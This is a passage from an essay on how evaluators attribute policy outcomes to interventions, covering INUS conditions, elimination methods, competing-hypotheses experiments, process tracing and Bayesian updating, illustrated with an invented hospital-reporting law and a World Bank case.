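It helps to work out the impact of several groups together. In both versions, removing any two groups stops the law, so a funder who paid for two of them had an impact of 100%. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) discusses a real case of this kind. CDC, the British government's development finance institution, tries to draw private investors into poor countries. The investors may also need another development bank to put in money, or a change in tax rules, so the paper calls it unreasonable to credit CDC with the whole investment. It suggests considering interventions together when they are too entangled to separate.

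Shapley values prevent the double counting, but the funder also needs to know that it could have dropped one group in the second version and none in the first, and Shapley values don't show this. Calculating them also requires guessing what every possible combination of groups would have achieved. Three groups have seven possible combinations, and only one of them happened.

The zeros in the table also depend on hindsight. Before the campaigns began, nobody could be sure that all three groups would do their part. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, and any two were enough, the law had about a 90% chance of passing with three groups and a 64% chance with two. Each group therefore added about 26 percentage points to the law's chance, so a group that turned out to be redundant may still have been a sensible precaution.

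Redundancy also depends on how the evaluator describes the outcome. Epidemiologists use a model much like Mackie's, in which several component causes make up a sufficient cause of a disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as something necessary for it to occur *at the moment it did*, with other conditions fixed. If two groups would have got the law passed eventually, but the third got it passed a year sooner, the third was a cause of its passing when it did, and a funder may well care about that year.

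### A backup that nobody used

In the pre-emption case, the patients' association shelved its own campaign because the small group was already at work, so the small group again had almost no counterfactual impact. But Mackie's test gives a different result here.

Mackie discusses a crime that Smith and Jones commit for a gang whose boss would otherwise have sent someone else. The crime would have happened anyway, but Mackie still counts their actions as its cause. The boss's backup plan required Smith and Jones not to act, so once they acted, the backup was never complete. In the same way, the association's campaign depended on the small group's absence, so no second sufficient package was ever in place. All four of Mackie's claims therefore hold for the small group.

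If the association had gone ahead anyway, and either campaign would have been enough, neither group would pass Mackie's test. His fourth claim is therefore about what was actually in place, and an evaluator can often find that out by asking whether the association held its meetings and printed its leaflets. It is much harder to find out what would have happened without the small group.

Shapley values are odd in this case. They give the association half the credit for a campaign it never ran, because the calculation depends on what each group *could* have done. (What the small group's funder really bought was the association's free time, which might have been worth something if the association used it well.)

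### Trivial causes

Any package of causes includes some uninteresting conditions. The legislature's roof had to stay up, and a courier had to deliver the briefing. Each was a necessary part of the package that produced the law, so each seems to be a cause.

Mackie's answer to the problem of the roof is that every causal question is about a difference within some range of cases, which he calls the *causal field*. Someone who asks what caused a man's skin cancer may want to know why he has it now and didn't before, and the answer could be a dose of radiation. But if the question is why he got cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation didn't, radiation can't be the answer, because every man in the field was exposed to it. An evaluator who asks why the hospital law passed this year and not in the previous ten can ignore the roof because it was up in all those years.

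Mackie concedes that it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause. This gives an evaluator some room to choose her answer. If she asks why the law passed this year and not last year, when the group was already campaigning, she will tend to credit the scandal. If she compares this year with the years before the group existed, the group becomes a possible cause. She should at least state which comparison she is making.

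The courier came only this year, so he is not part of the causal field, the fixed background that Mackie excludes from the causes. Anyone could have replaced him, but he still counts as a cause because Mackie allows causes to be replaceable. A contribution claim is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also has some idea how easily something else would have taken the intervention's place.

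Mayne loosened the test further by allowing a factor to be "likely" necessary and a package to be "likely" sufficient, because hardly anything in social life guarantees a result. But the evaluator Rick Davies, commenting on Mayne's 2012 brief, worried that this would make contribution much too easy to claim. He quoted Michael Patton's similar concern that contribution is such a weak criterion that "a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely". Restoring Mackie's fourth claim would help, because a group that did everything right could still fail the test.

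### How much a cause mattered

A factor either is an INUS condition or isn't, so the test can't show how much it mattered.

Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, argued that there are likely no quantitative answers to questions of relative importance, and that evaluators should first decide which factors to compare and what they mean by "importance". He offered four possible meanings: how much influence people think a factor had, the role it played, the money spent on it, and the size of the constraint it removed.

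These meanings can produce opposite rankings. The patients' association was twenty times as important as the small group by money spent, but the small group could come first by constraint removed, if the lack of a definition was what had held up the bill. The ranking by perceived influence depends on whom the evaluator asks, and people judge influence badly for all the reasons White and Phillips give. Choosing a meaning first makes the disagreement clearer, but a funder can't learn from any of the four, except perhaps the last, what would have happened without its grant. Removing the biggest constraint matters a lot if nobody else was about to remove it.

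Ton and colleagues, including Mayne, were more hopeful about quantifying contributions. They note that people who commission evaluations often want to know how large a contribution was, partly to account for their spending. They propose comparing the contributions of different actors to conclude, for example, that CDC was the most important *financial* contributor to a change in a given country. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Ton and his co-authors also developed *contribution scores*, which evaluators use to assess and rank the causal factors behind a result, and applied them to a business coaching program.

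A ranking is more informative than a bare claim of contribution, and it can show a funder that its project was a minor factor, but it isn't an estimate of effect. If any two of the three groups were enough to get the law passed, one of them could rank first on every reasonable scale and still have had no counterfactual impact. If all three were needed, the law would have failed without the group that ranked last.

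### Four accounts of causation

*Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis* (Palenberg, 2023) traces how Mayne's thinking changed and identifies four accounts of causation that bear on contribution analysis: counterfactual, INUS, generative and probabilistic. The generative account, which comes from the realists, is based on the process behind the effect. In the probabilistic account, a cause makes its effect more likely. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Palenberg holds that the generative account is central to contribution analysis and that the approach also draws on the INUS and probabilistic accounts.

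The accounts often give the same answer, but they differ when efforts overlap. In the version where any two groups were enough, an evaluator who traces how each group won over its own legislators will find three working processes and call all three groups causes. The probabilistic account also counts all three as causes, since each raised the chance of the law beforehand. The counterfactual account counts none of them. On the INUS account, the answer depends on whether the evaluator keeps Mackie's fourth claim.

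Mayne wrote in 2011 that contribution analysis "does not involve a counterfactual-based argument", which is hard to reconcile with the definition he adopted a year later. Calling the briefing a necessary part of a package means that the rest of the package would not have been enough without it, and that is a counterfactual claim. It is narrower than the funder's claim because it ignores whatever lay outside the package. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a commentary on the 1974 book, Mackie made the wider claim, that the effect would not have happened without the cause, central to our ordinary idea of causation.

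Palenberg concludes that contribution analysis can flexibly combine elements of the different accounts of causation. Combining them helps evaluators look for evidence, since a document might show a process and a date might rule out a rival explanation. It is riskier when they write up the result. If they have traced a process and report that the campaign "made a difference", most funders will take them to mean that the law would have failed without it. Evaluators should say whether they have shown that or have only traced how the campaign contributed.

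### Comparing packages across cases

With enough cases, evaluators can test whether a package is sufficient and which of its parts are redundant. *Qualitative comparative analysis*, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed, does this by comparing combinations of conditions.

The evaluator picks a handful of conditions and records, for each case, which were present and whether the outcome occurred. She then groups the cases by their combination of conditions and looks for combinations that the outcome always follows. Finally, she simplifies those combinations. If hospital laws passed wherever a small expert group and a patients' association both campaigned, with or without a nurses' union, she can drop the union from that combination. The result is a list of alternative combinations in the same form as Mackie's formula, (A and X) or Y.

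Comparing twenty countries with similar campaigns might show which of the two versions of the hospital story is right. If the law passed in the countries where only two groups campaigned, any two were enough. If it failed there and passed only where all three campaigned, all three were needed.

Evidence from a single country can't show which version is right. Three conditions can be present or absent in eight combinations, and one country provides only one of them. Here, all three groups campaigned and the law passed, which fits both versions. It also fits a third, in which the scandal alone got the law passed and the groups made no difference. Telling these versions apart would require evidence from combinations that didn't occur here.

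Each added condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten conditions give 1,024. Even with a large set of cases, most combinations will have none, and specialists in the method disagree about what, if anything, an evaluator may assume about the empty ones. The countries will also differ in ways she didn't record.

Befani places this kind of analysis between comparing a single cause with its effect and tracing a whole process. It suits an evaluator who knows which conditions were present but little about how they worked. Someone evaluating a single law usually has a lot of detail about one process but no other cases to compare it with.

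## Ruling out other possible causes

An evaluator studying a single law cannot collect more cases, but can list the possible causes of an outcome and look for evidence that rules them out, much as a detective does with murder suspects. The philosopher Michael Scriven built an evaluation method on this comparison and called it the *modus operandi method*, after the police term for a criminal's usual way of working. His chapter on it came out in 1976, though BetterEvaluation dates an earlier printing to 1974. In *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology*, Scriven (2008) presented the same kind of reasoning under the name *general elimination methodology*.

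### How the method works

Scriven assumes that every event on the scale of everyday life has a cause. To find it, the evaluator goes through four steps:

1. List the possible causes of outcomes of this kind.
2. For each one, write down its modus operandi, meaning the events or conditions that must be present if that cause was at work.
3. Look for those traces in the case.
4. Strike out every cause whose traces are missing or incomplete.

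Whatever is left is the cause. If several are left, Scriven calls them co-causes.

Experts often know the lists of possible causes from memory. A competent mechanic knows the faults that can make an engine rattle, and a detective knows the usual motives for murder. The detective then identifies suspects by asking who had one of those motives, as well as the means and the opportunity.

Scriven himself used the method to study aid to very poor farmers in East Africa. The farmers became substantially better off after the aid arrived and stayed better off for a few years. That could have been a coincidence, so he describes checking for more than a dozen other possible causes, including government programs, other charities, money sent home by relatives with well-paid jobs elsewhere, higher milk prices, and a run of good weather. Most of these are easy to check. For example, money sent home can't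 explain the gains of a family with nobody working elsewhere.

### The suspects in the hospital case

For the hospital-reporting law, the evaluator can start with the campaign and the five other possible causes from the funder's list. Suppose she finds the following.

| Possible cause | Trace it should have left | What she finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small group's campaign | The group's definition in drafts written after its briefing, and in none before | It first appears nine days after the briefing | Stays |
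| The newspaper scandal | A sudden change in the committee's plans after the story | The committee brought its hearings forward by four months that week | Stays |
| The new health minister | Ministry work on the bill, or pressure on members | No ministry papers on the bill until after the vote | Struck out |
| The patients' association | Meetings with the committee, or its demands in the text | Neither | Struck out |
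| The neighboring country's law | Staff notes about it, or borrowed clauses | Neither | Struck out |
| The hospitals' change of mind | A withdrawn objection before undecided members committed themselves | They withdrew it afterwards | Struck out |

The conclusion about the minister is the least certain, because ministers can speak privately with colleagues and leave no written record. A lack of evidence counts against a cause only if the evaluator would probably have found evidence had that cause been at work.

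She must also choose carefully which possible causes to list. Scriven notes that such lists usually contain causes at a certain distance from the effect. The hospitals' change of mind came late, and the campaign could have caused it. If the hospitals had withdrawn their objection earlier, she would have needed to find out why before treating the withdrawal as a rival to the campaign.

### An argument with a weak premise

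Stripped down, elimination is what logicians call a disjunctive argument:

- The law passed because of A, B or C.
- It did not pass because of B or C.
- Therefore it passed because of A.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if its premises are. The evaluator can check the claim about B and C against documents and interviews, but checking that A, B and C are the only possibilities is much harder. Befani points out that nobody can claim to have considered every element of reality. Scriven concedes that with new kinds of effect "we may not be certain the list is complete", and advises working with the list we have and extending it when necessary.

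The gap can matter a lot. Suppose the evaluator starts out giving A a probability of 0.3, B 0.3 and C 0.2, and reserves 0.2 for causes she hasn't thought of. She then rules out B and C completely. Only A and the unlisted causes remain, and she rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

**probability of A = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6**

She has eliminated every rival on her list, and there is still a 40% chance that the cause is something she never considered. Ruling out B and C raises the probabilities of A and the unlisted causes in the same proportion, so A is still only one and a half times as likely as the unlisted causes combined. If she had reserved no probability for unlisted causes, she would have concluded that A was certain. To reach 90% for A by elimination alone, she would have had to start with only about 3% on unlisted causes.

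Even 0.6 is too high if she can miss a trace. If B and C each had a one-in-five chance of leaving nothing she could find, B would keep 0.06 and C 0.04 before the probabilities are rescaled. A's probability would then be 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

She can do better with evidence for A itself, which is also part of Scriven's method. If the bill repeats a misprint from the group's briefing, that is evidence against nearly every other source of the definition, including ones she never listed. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the misprint is under each explanation.

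She can also look for more rival explanations. TASO's *General Elimination Methodology*, a briefing from a British center for evidence on higher education, says that evaluators generally find them through interviews or workshops with stakeholders. Contribution analysts have a template for this, the Relevant Explanation Finder. In the hospital case, she should include people who would like someone else to get the credit, such as the minister's staff, because the group's friends will probably all suggest the same few rivals. She still won't have seen hundreds of similar cases, as a mechanic has with engines.

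The list of possible causes matters less when the aim is only to rule out one of them. According to *About Eliminating Improbable Causes*, US Environmental Protection Agency guidance on investigating ecological damage, elimination works particularly well when there are few alternatives. If the only question is whether a source with a permit caused the damage, investigators can stop once they have ruled it out. Likewise, if the group's definition appeared in a draft older than its briefing, the evaluator could reject the claim that the committee took it from the briefing, without knowing where it did come from.

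Scriven argues that randomized trials rest on the same logic of elimination, and that elimination established smoking as a cause of lung cancer without any trials in people. Both points seem right, but neither helps much in evaluating a single law. A trial doesn't need a complete list of other possible causes because it is randomized, and researchers on smoking had a vast body of studies to draw on. Scriven also objects that people in social trials usually know whether they are getting the treatment, and that this knowledge may affect the results. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the evaluator's list any more complete.

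### When causes work together

The calculation also assumes that exactly one thing caused the law. In the invented case, the evaluator can't rule out either the campaign or the scandal, so Scriven would call them co-causes. The law may have needed both, or the scandal may have been enough alone, and the evaluator would find the same traces either way.

Ruling out one cause can make another less likely. In the calculation, A had to become more likely whenever B became less likely. But suppose A is the campaign and B is the scandal, and the group could only have persuaded a committee that was already alarmed. If the evaluator finds that the scandal made no impression on the committee, the campaign becomes a less likely cause too.

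Evaluators who rule out causes by comparing cases can also reject real ones. Under John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, as Befani describes it, a researcher rejects a suspected cause if it sometimes occurs without the effect, or if the effect sometimes occurs without it. An INUS condition, such as the short circuit in Mackie's house fire, will generally fail both tests, so a researcher who followed these rules would wrongly reject it. Looking for traces within a single case avoids this error, because scorched wiring in the house is evidence about that fire regardless of what happened in other houses.

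Looking for traces of a cause doesn't establish what would have happened without it, and Scriven doesn't intend it to. He describes a baseball outfielder who makes an easy catch while a teammate stands behind him, ready to take the ball if he misses. The outfielder made the catch, even though his teammate would have caught the ball anyway. Similarly, the funder can't tell from the table whether the patients' association did nothing only because the small group was already at work.

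### Experiments on a similar technique

Psychologists have run several experiments on a related technique, the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. She favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Heuer hoped this would counteract *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

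Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, randomly assigned 227 Canadian graduates to judge six invented graffiti cases with or without the technique. In each case the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist, and the evidence was a background check and statements from two informants, whose reliability varied. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments were coherent, meaning consistent with one another. They had asked everyone beforehand to put numbers on terms such as "likely" and "completely reliable", which let them work out what each person's own numbers implied.

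The technique produced no gain on any of the measures where they could compare the two groups:

- People in both groups gave the two possibilities probabilities that added up to more than 100%, by 13 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the type of case.
- When they had to choose, their choice matched their own probabilities only 74% of the time.
- Their probabilities were on average 13 points away from 50%, when their own numbers implied 33.
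- Some cases were mirror images of each other, so the answers should have mirrored each other too. They were off by 22 points with the technique and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

People using the technique also gave worthless evidence roughly 30% of the weight they gave perfectly reliable evidence. The researchers didn't measure this in the other group, so they can't tell whether the technique caused it.

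Those participants were lay people, but *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an earlier test of 50 working analysts at a British intelligence organization, a random half of whom had been trained in the technique. The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given twelve facts about him and the size of each tribe. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the most probable tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose choice could be scored. The trained analysts were more likely to use all twelve facts and to consider which ones best distinguished the tribes. But only three of them took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities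 that the same analysts gave and found that the trained group’s were less coherent and marginally less accurate.

Karvetski and Mandel cite other discouraging results. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel ran with a colleague, users of the technique treated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. The main favorable result comes from Paul Lehner and colleagues, who reported in 2008 that the technique reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis, but not in people with experience. Their study had only 24 participants across four conditions.

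Trials with legal cases have gone no better. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either the technique or some general facts about bias, and the technique gave no advantage. In the newest trial, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child abuse as if hired by the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the defense emphasized evidence against the allegation more than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, and the technique did not significantly change this. According to product-on-purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in an online library of reasoning techniques, Otzipka had found a year earlier that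 the technique made 222 law students more confident in their views of a suspect's guilt without reducing bias.

These are good reasons not to expect much from filling in a matrix, but they are weaker evidence against Scriven's method. The cases were invented, and the comparison groups were often ruling out alternatives too. Fourteen of the 25 untrained British analysts drew a similar matrix without being told to, and a 1999 court ruling already requires German expert witnesses to test alternative hypotheses. The matrix technique is also vaguer than Scriven's method, because Heuer never defined "consistent" and almost any document is consistent with the claim that a campaign influenced a law. Evaluators have much less room for interpretation if they wrote down beforehand that the group's wording should appear only in drafts after the briefing.

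The experiments also leave out the hardest part of an evaluator's job, which is noticing when a possible cause is missing from the list. Karvetski and Mandel told their participants that the suspect was one of two things, and the British analysts knew there were four tribes, so neither group had to look for other possibilities.

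## Process tracing, or following the evidence through a single case

An evaluator who has ruled out rival causes still needs positive evidence for the one that remains, such as the misprint shared by the briefing and the bill. *Process tracing* is a method for finding such evidence at each step between a suspected cause and its outcome, and for judging how strong it is. Dowding's *Process Tracing* says that Alexander George brought the term into political science from cognitive psychology in 1979, and describes the method as an attempt to make historical storytelling more systematic.

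### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how certain we are to find it if the hypothesis is true and how likely we are to find it if the hypothesis is false. Combining the two gives four kinds of test. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out what follows from passing or failing each one. In the examples here, the hypothesis is that the committee took its definition of a serious error from the small group's briefing.

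| Test | Example | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Straw in the wind*: the evidence might be missing even if the hypothesis is true, and might turn up even if it is false | A committee aide remembers the group as helpful | Slightly more plausible, and rivals slightly less so | Slightly less plausible, and rivals slightly more so |
| *Hoop*: the evidence must be there if the hypothesis is true, but could easily be there anyway | The briefing arrived before the definition appeared in a draft | Still in the running, and rivals somewhat weaker | Eliminated, and rivals somewhat stronger |
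| *Smoking gun*: the evidence might be missing even if the hypothesis is true, but is very unlikely if it is false | The draft repeats a misprint from the briefing | Confirmed, and rivals much weaker | Somewhat weaker, and rivals somewhat stronger |
| *Doubly decisive*: the evidence must be there if the hypothesis is true, and is very unlikely if it is false | A complete drafting log gives the briefing as the source of the clause | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated, and rivals much stronger |

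The same clue can belong in different rows. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, who was carrying an odd surgical knife, dies of a blow to the head. If hardly anyone would carry such a knife for an innocent reason, it is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that he meant to injure the horse. If carrying one is only a little unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, a distinctive phrase in a bill is a smoking gun if only the group ever used it, but it is very weak evidence if a foreign health agency has used it for years. An evaluator can't tell which it is until she has searched for earlier uses.

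Single tests that both confirm one explanation and rule out the others are rare, so Collier suggests combining weaker ones. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story, Holmes uses hoop tests to rule out a suspicious stranger and the trainer himself. That leaves the horse, and several straws in the wind suggest that it kicked the trainer. This is Scriven's argument by elimination, applied to a short list of suspects.

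Dowding points out that researchers seldom apply the tests this neatly. Even a careful article on the method by Andrew Bennett leaves readers to work out which evidence belongs to which test, and most researchers tell their story and present the evidence that fits it. Thinking in terms of the tests is still useful because it prompts an evaluator to ask whether she would have found each document even if her explanation were wrong.

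### Who did what, and why

In *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, Beach and Raimondo (2025) adapt the method for evaluators. They begin with a *process theory of change*, which breaks a theory of change down into who did what, and why that led the next person to act. To keep it manageable, they identify the main barriers to the outcome. For each barrier, they describe an *episode*, a short run of interactions that could have overcome it, and give the actor, the action and the reason for each part.

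An ordinary theory of change for the hospital campaign might have a box reading "the committee adopts the group's definition". A process theory of change would replace it with something like this:

- The group's analyst sends the committee's clerk a one-page definition, because the clerk has complained that members keep arguing about what to count.
- The clerk pastes it into the next draft, because hearings start in a week and nobody else has offered any wording.
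- The chair keeps it, because the hospitals' lawyers say they can live with it.

If these things happened, they probably left traces. Beach and Raimondo divide the traces into evidence that evaluators *need to find* and evidence they would *love to find*. Raimondo's *Process Tracing* equates these with hoop tests and smoking-gun tests, respectively. Here, the evaluator needs to find evidence that the analyst's page reached the clerk before the draft went out, and she would love to find an email in which the clerk asks permission to copy the page.

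The "because" clauses are the hardest to document, since people rarely write down their reasons. They are also the most useful to anyone who wants to repeat the success. If the clerk used the definition only because of the deadline, the group should in future spend less time on its arguments and more on tracking the committee's schedule.

### A World Bank report and a reform plan

Beach and Raimondo demonstrate the method on a case from the World Bank's evaluation of its own work in a middle-income country, which they don't name because the subject is sensitive. Over four years, the Bank produced and promoted a diagnostic report on the country's development. A few years after publication, the government adopted a reform plan with similar ideas, and the evaluators wanted to know whether the report had helped shape it.

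They identified three barriers:

1. **Policymakers didn't recognize the problem.** They talked about poverty in particular regions but not about the country's whole model of development, although growth was slowing. The Bank got their attention with a flattering comparison. The country ranked well against its neighbors once the measure of national wealth included intangible capital, and the authorities wanted to discuss how to make better use of their people and institutions.
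2. **They didn't know what the solutions might be.** The Bank's report had to be blunt enough to help without crossing any "red lines" that would give officials an excuse to dismiss it.
3. **They had no worked-out policy.** The Bank had to get its ideas into the official plan without provoking resentment of outside interference.

The evaluators traced two pathways past the second barrier, because the authorities had asked both the Bank and a domestic think tank for a report. In the first pathway, Bank staff discussed their drafts with key officials. The officials felt heard, so they came to see the ideas as partly theirs and championed them. They also warned the Bank which proposals would be unacceptable. In the second, Bank staff met the think tank's experts about once a month. The experts also felt heard, gave feedback, and put some of the Bank's ideas into their own report, which had more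 influence because it came from a trusted national source.

The evaluators had trouble getting evidence from anyone outside the Bank. Despite many attempts, they never interviewed the national officials. The think tank answered a list of questions with a brief statement that confirmed feedback on one topic and was vague about the rest. Bank staff could say whom they had met and how often, but several years later they had forgotten the details of the conversations.

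So the evaluators turned to documents. They took the think tank's earlier publications as a baseline and tracked when each idea was added, kept or dropped in successive drafts of the Bank's report and in the think tank's report to the government. Many of the ideas were absent from the think tank's earlier publications but appeared in the Bank's early drafts and again in the think tank's report.

They also found an official address in which the head of state cited the World Bank as a justification for changing direction and gave specific details of problems the Bank had identified. They hadn't expected this in a country so wary of outsiders. They couldn't confirm that his advisers had used the Bank's report, but they could show that official documents framed the issues much as the Bank did, that the Bank had framed them that way first, and that no other published report had done so. When they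 compared the final reform plan with the Bank's report and with other reports available in the country, they found fairly strong evidence that the people in charge of the plan had used the Bank's conclusions.

Beach and Raimondo started out rather skeptical of the Bank's influence but concluded that the process "very probably" worked as they had theorized. On their scale, adapted from a 1968 CIA report, that phrase means a probability of 80%. They chose the phrase by judging the evidence as a whole, without formal Bayesian updating, and they advise most evaluators to leave the numbers out of their reports.

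### How far the evidence supports the verdict

The verdict of "very probably" covers both what happened and why, but the evidence for what happened is much stronger. Beach and Raimondo write that most of the evidence they expected for the officials' pathway was evidence they needed to find, and that interviews with the officials might have supplied evidence they would love to find. Without those interviews, the claim that officials championed the reforms *because* they felt ownership had passed some hoop tests but no smoking-gun test. For the think tank, they acknowledge that they have no confirming evidence of ownership. They also hold that a robust finding needs distinctive evidence for every key episode, trustworthy sources and broad access to the record. By that standard, "very probably" is fair for the claim that ideas from the report reached the plan, but too strong for the explanation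 of how the Bank won people over.

The speech has a similar limitation. It is close to smoking-gun evidence that the Bank's ideas reached the head of state, since he could hardly have given those details otherwise. But politicians who have already made up their minds also like to cite an authority, so the speech is only straw-in-the-wind evidence that the report changed his mind.

Another difficulty is that much of the evidence came from the Bank. Its staff gave the interviews, and the project documents came from their own files. Beach and Raimondo call sources independent if they could not have influenced each other. Two colleagues who give matching accounts may be separate witnesses, but they may also have agreed on a story or, without meaning to mislead anyone, talked about the project so often that they now share one memory of it. Almost everyone whom evaluators interview also has a stake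 in the project, so Beach and Raimondo recommend checking interviews against other kinds of evidence. An evaluator should count the Bank's interviews and documents as closer to one source than to several.

Raimondo works in the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which exists to judge the Bank's work, and Beach is at Aarhus University in Denmark. The comparison of drafts doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill, but somebody had to decide which passages were similar enough to count as the same idea. A second reader with no connection to the Bank could check those decisions, but only with access to the documents, which outsiders can't find because the country isn't named.

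The evaluators also chose this case as a likely success, because they already had some knowledge that the Bank had influenced the government's policy. That is a sensible way to learn how influence works, but it can't show how often the Bank has influence. It also makes a resemblance between a report and a plan weaker evidence of influence. If such resemblances arise by coincidence in one country out of twenty, someone who looks through forty countries for a promising case should expect to find two coincidences. Whatever drew the evaluators to this country therefore can't count again as evidence about it, but details they discovered later can, such as particular wording in the plan.

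### Learning from a rival or absorbing it

Early in the evaluation, some evidence suggested that the think tank's ideas had shaped the reform agenda more than the Bank's report had, which would have been a rival explanation. After investigating further, the evaluators learned how closely the Bank had worked with the think tank, and concluded that the Bank's ideas had shaped the think tank's report. The earlier evidence therefore supported the claim that the Bank had influenced the agenda.

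Revisions like this are often correct. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, Zaks (2017) calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" and objects that the existing guidance on process tracing explicitly covers only these. Collier endorsed the point in a note he added to his article in 2019. The table's implications for rival explanations therefore hold fully only when the explanations can't both be true.

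But any evaluator with a favorite hypothesis can make the same move. Dowding describes an "honest detective's problem". Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient to look for evidence that would convict that person, which makes them less likely to find evidence against anyone else. Examining a second suspect helps, but investigators may still play up the evidence against the first. Here the Bank was the prime suspect from the start, and the investigation of the main alternative explanation found the Bank behind that too.

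As with realist configurations, revising a theory counts as learning only if the evaluators then test the new version. Beach and Raimondo recommend writing a new list of expected evidence after each revision and returning to the field.

The comparison of drafts was a real check, because finding the shared ideas in the think tank's early documents would have ruled out the Bank as their source. The reclassification was therefore at least partly learning. But two other explanations fit the same sequence of documents. The think tank's experts may have suggested the ideas in their meetings with the Bank, whose staff then wrote them down first. Or both organizations may have picked them up from the officials who commissioned the two reports. Records of the early meetings might settle this, but the evaluators couldn't get the think tank's records of its dealings with the Bank. Also, only "many"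 of the ideas in question were missing from the think tank's early documents, and the Bank deserves no credit for any the think tank already had.

### Why tracing a process doesn't show what would have happened without it

Recording every step of a process, like ticking off the boxes in a theory of change, doesn't prove that each step caused the next. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, discusses a version of this objection that Runhardt made in 2015. Runhardt's example is Bakke's study of the Second Chechen War. Bakke showed that schools and training camps opened after foreign fighters arrived, and that the rebels then used radical tactics such as suicide bombing, but not that the rebels would have avoided those tactics without the camps. Runhardt's remedy is to compare the case with similar wars that foreign fighters didn't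 join. Wang replies that researchers will rarely find wars that are similar enough.

Wang's own answer, which he calls partial, is to examine the details of the outcome, because different causes tend to produce outcomes with different features. If the Great Recession helped populist parties in Europe, they should have done best in the regions it hit hardest. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that changes in a cause bring corresponding changes in its effect. If a boy who shattered a bottle with a rock had thrown the rock a minute later, the bottle would have shattered a minute later.

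This suggests a good test for the hospital case. Suppose the group noticed a gap in its definition in May and sent the committee a corrected version. If the committee's June draft contained the same correction, that would be hard to explain unless the committee had copied it from the group.

The test would still explain only why the law contained this definition. Without the group, the committee might have borrowed the neighboring country's definition and passed the law in the same week. The same limit applies to the World Bank case. Growth was falling despite heavy public investment, and the authorities, under pressure from unrest, had also asked their own think tank for advice. The country would quite possibly have adopted a reform plan without the Bank, which more likely contributed to the plan's content.

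### From one case to others

Beach and Raimondo think one traced case shows that an intervention worked at least once, which makes it more plausible that it could work elsewhere. To claim more, evaluators have to trace other cases and check whether people in equivalent roles did equivalent things. Beach and Raimondo did this "lightly". They found that rankings had helped get the Bank's work noticed in at least four other cases, and that long discussions about framing and the cultivation of local champions had worked in other cases within the same country.

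Dowding takes a stricter view, arguing that a single case can show which process operated in that case and refute a claim about that case, but cannot test a general theory, because the theory may still hold everywhere else. A traced case can only contribute to a larger body of evidence that does test the theory.

The two positions are compatible, and the main difficulty is choosing the other cases. Beach and Raimondo attribute the success partly to decades of trust between the Bank and this government, and partly to the unusual freedom that the Bank's managers gave an enterprising team leader. Other projects in the same country benefit from the same trust, so they can't show whether the approach works without it. Evaluators also need to trace failures. A ranking may have played a part in every traced success, but if the Bank has also published many rankings that no government noticed, advice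 to publish one will help a country team little.

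## Putting probabilities on case evidence

Beach and Raimondo arrived at "very probably" by judging the World Bank evidence as a whole. Other evaluators calculate the probability using Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian process tracing*, the evaluator starts with a *prior*, the probability she gives a hypothesis before looking at a piece of evidence. She then uses the rule to calculate the *posterior*, the probability she should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

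The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule is then

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence should not change the evaluator's confidence in the hypothesis, however well it fits.

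### The hospital case in numbers

Suppose the evaluator gives a prior probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the small group influenced the hospital-reporting bill. She plans to check two things.

The first is whether the bill contains the group's wording. Legislative drafters rewrite most of what they receive, so she puts the chance of finding the wording at only 0.4 even if the group had influence. If it had none, a match would be a coincidence, and she puts the chance at 0.02. The second is whether the group met the bill's sponsor. She puts the chance of a meeting at 0.95 if the group had influence and, because the sponsor met a lot of people, at 0.6 if it had none.

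| What she finds | Probability if the group had influence | Probability if it had none | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
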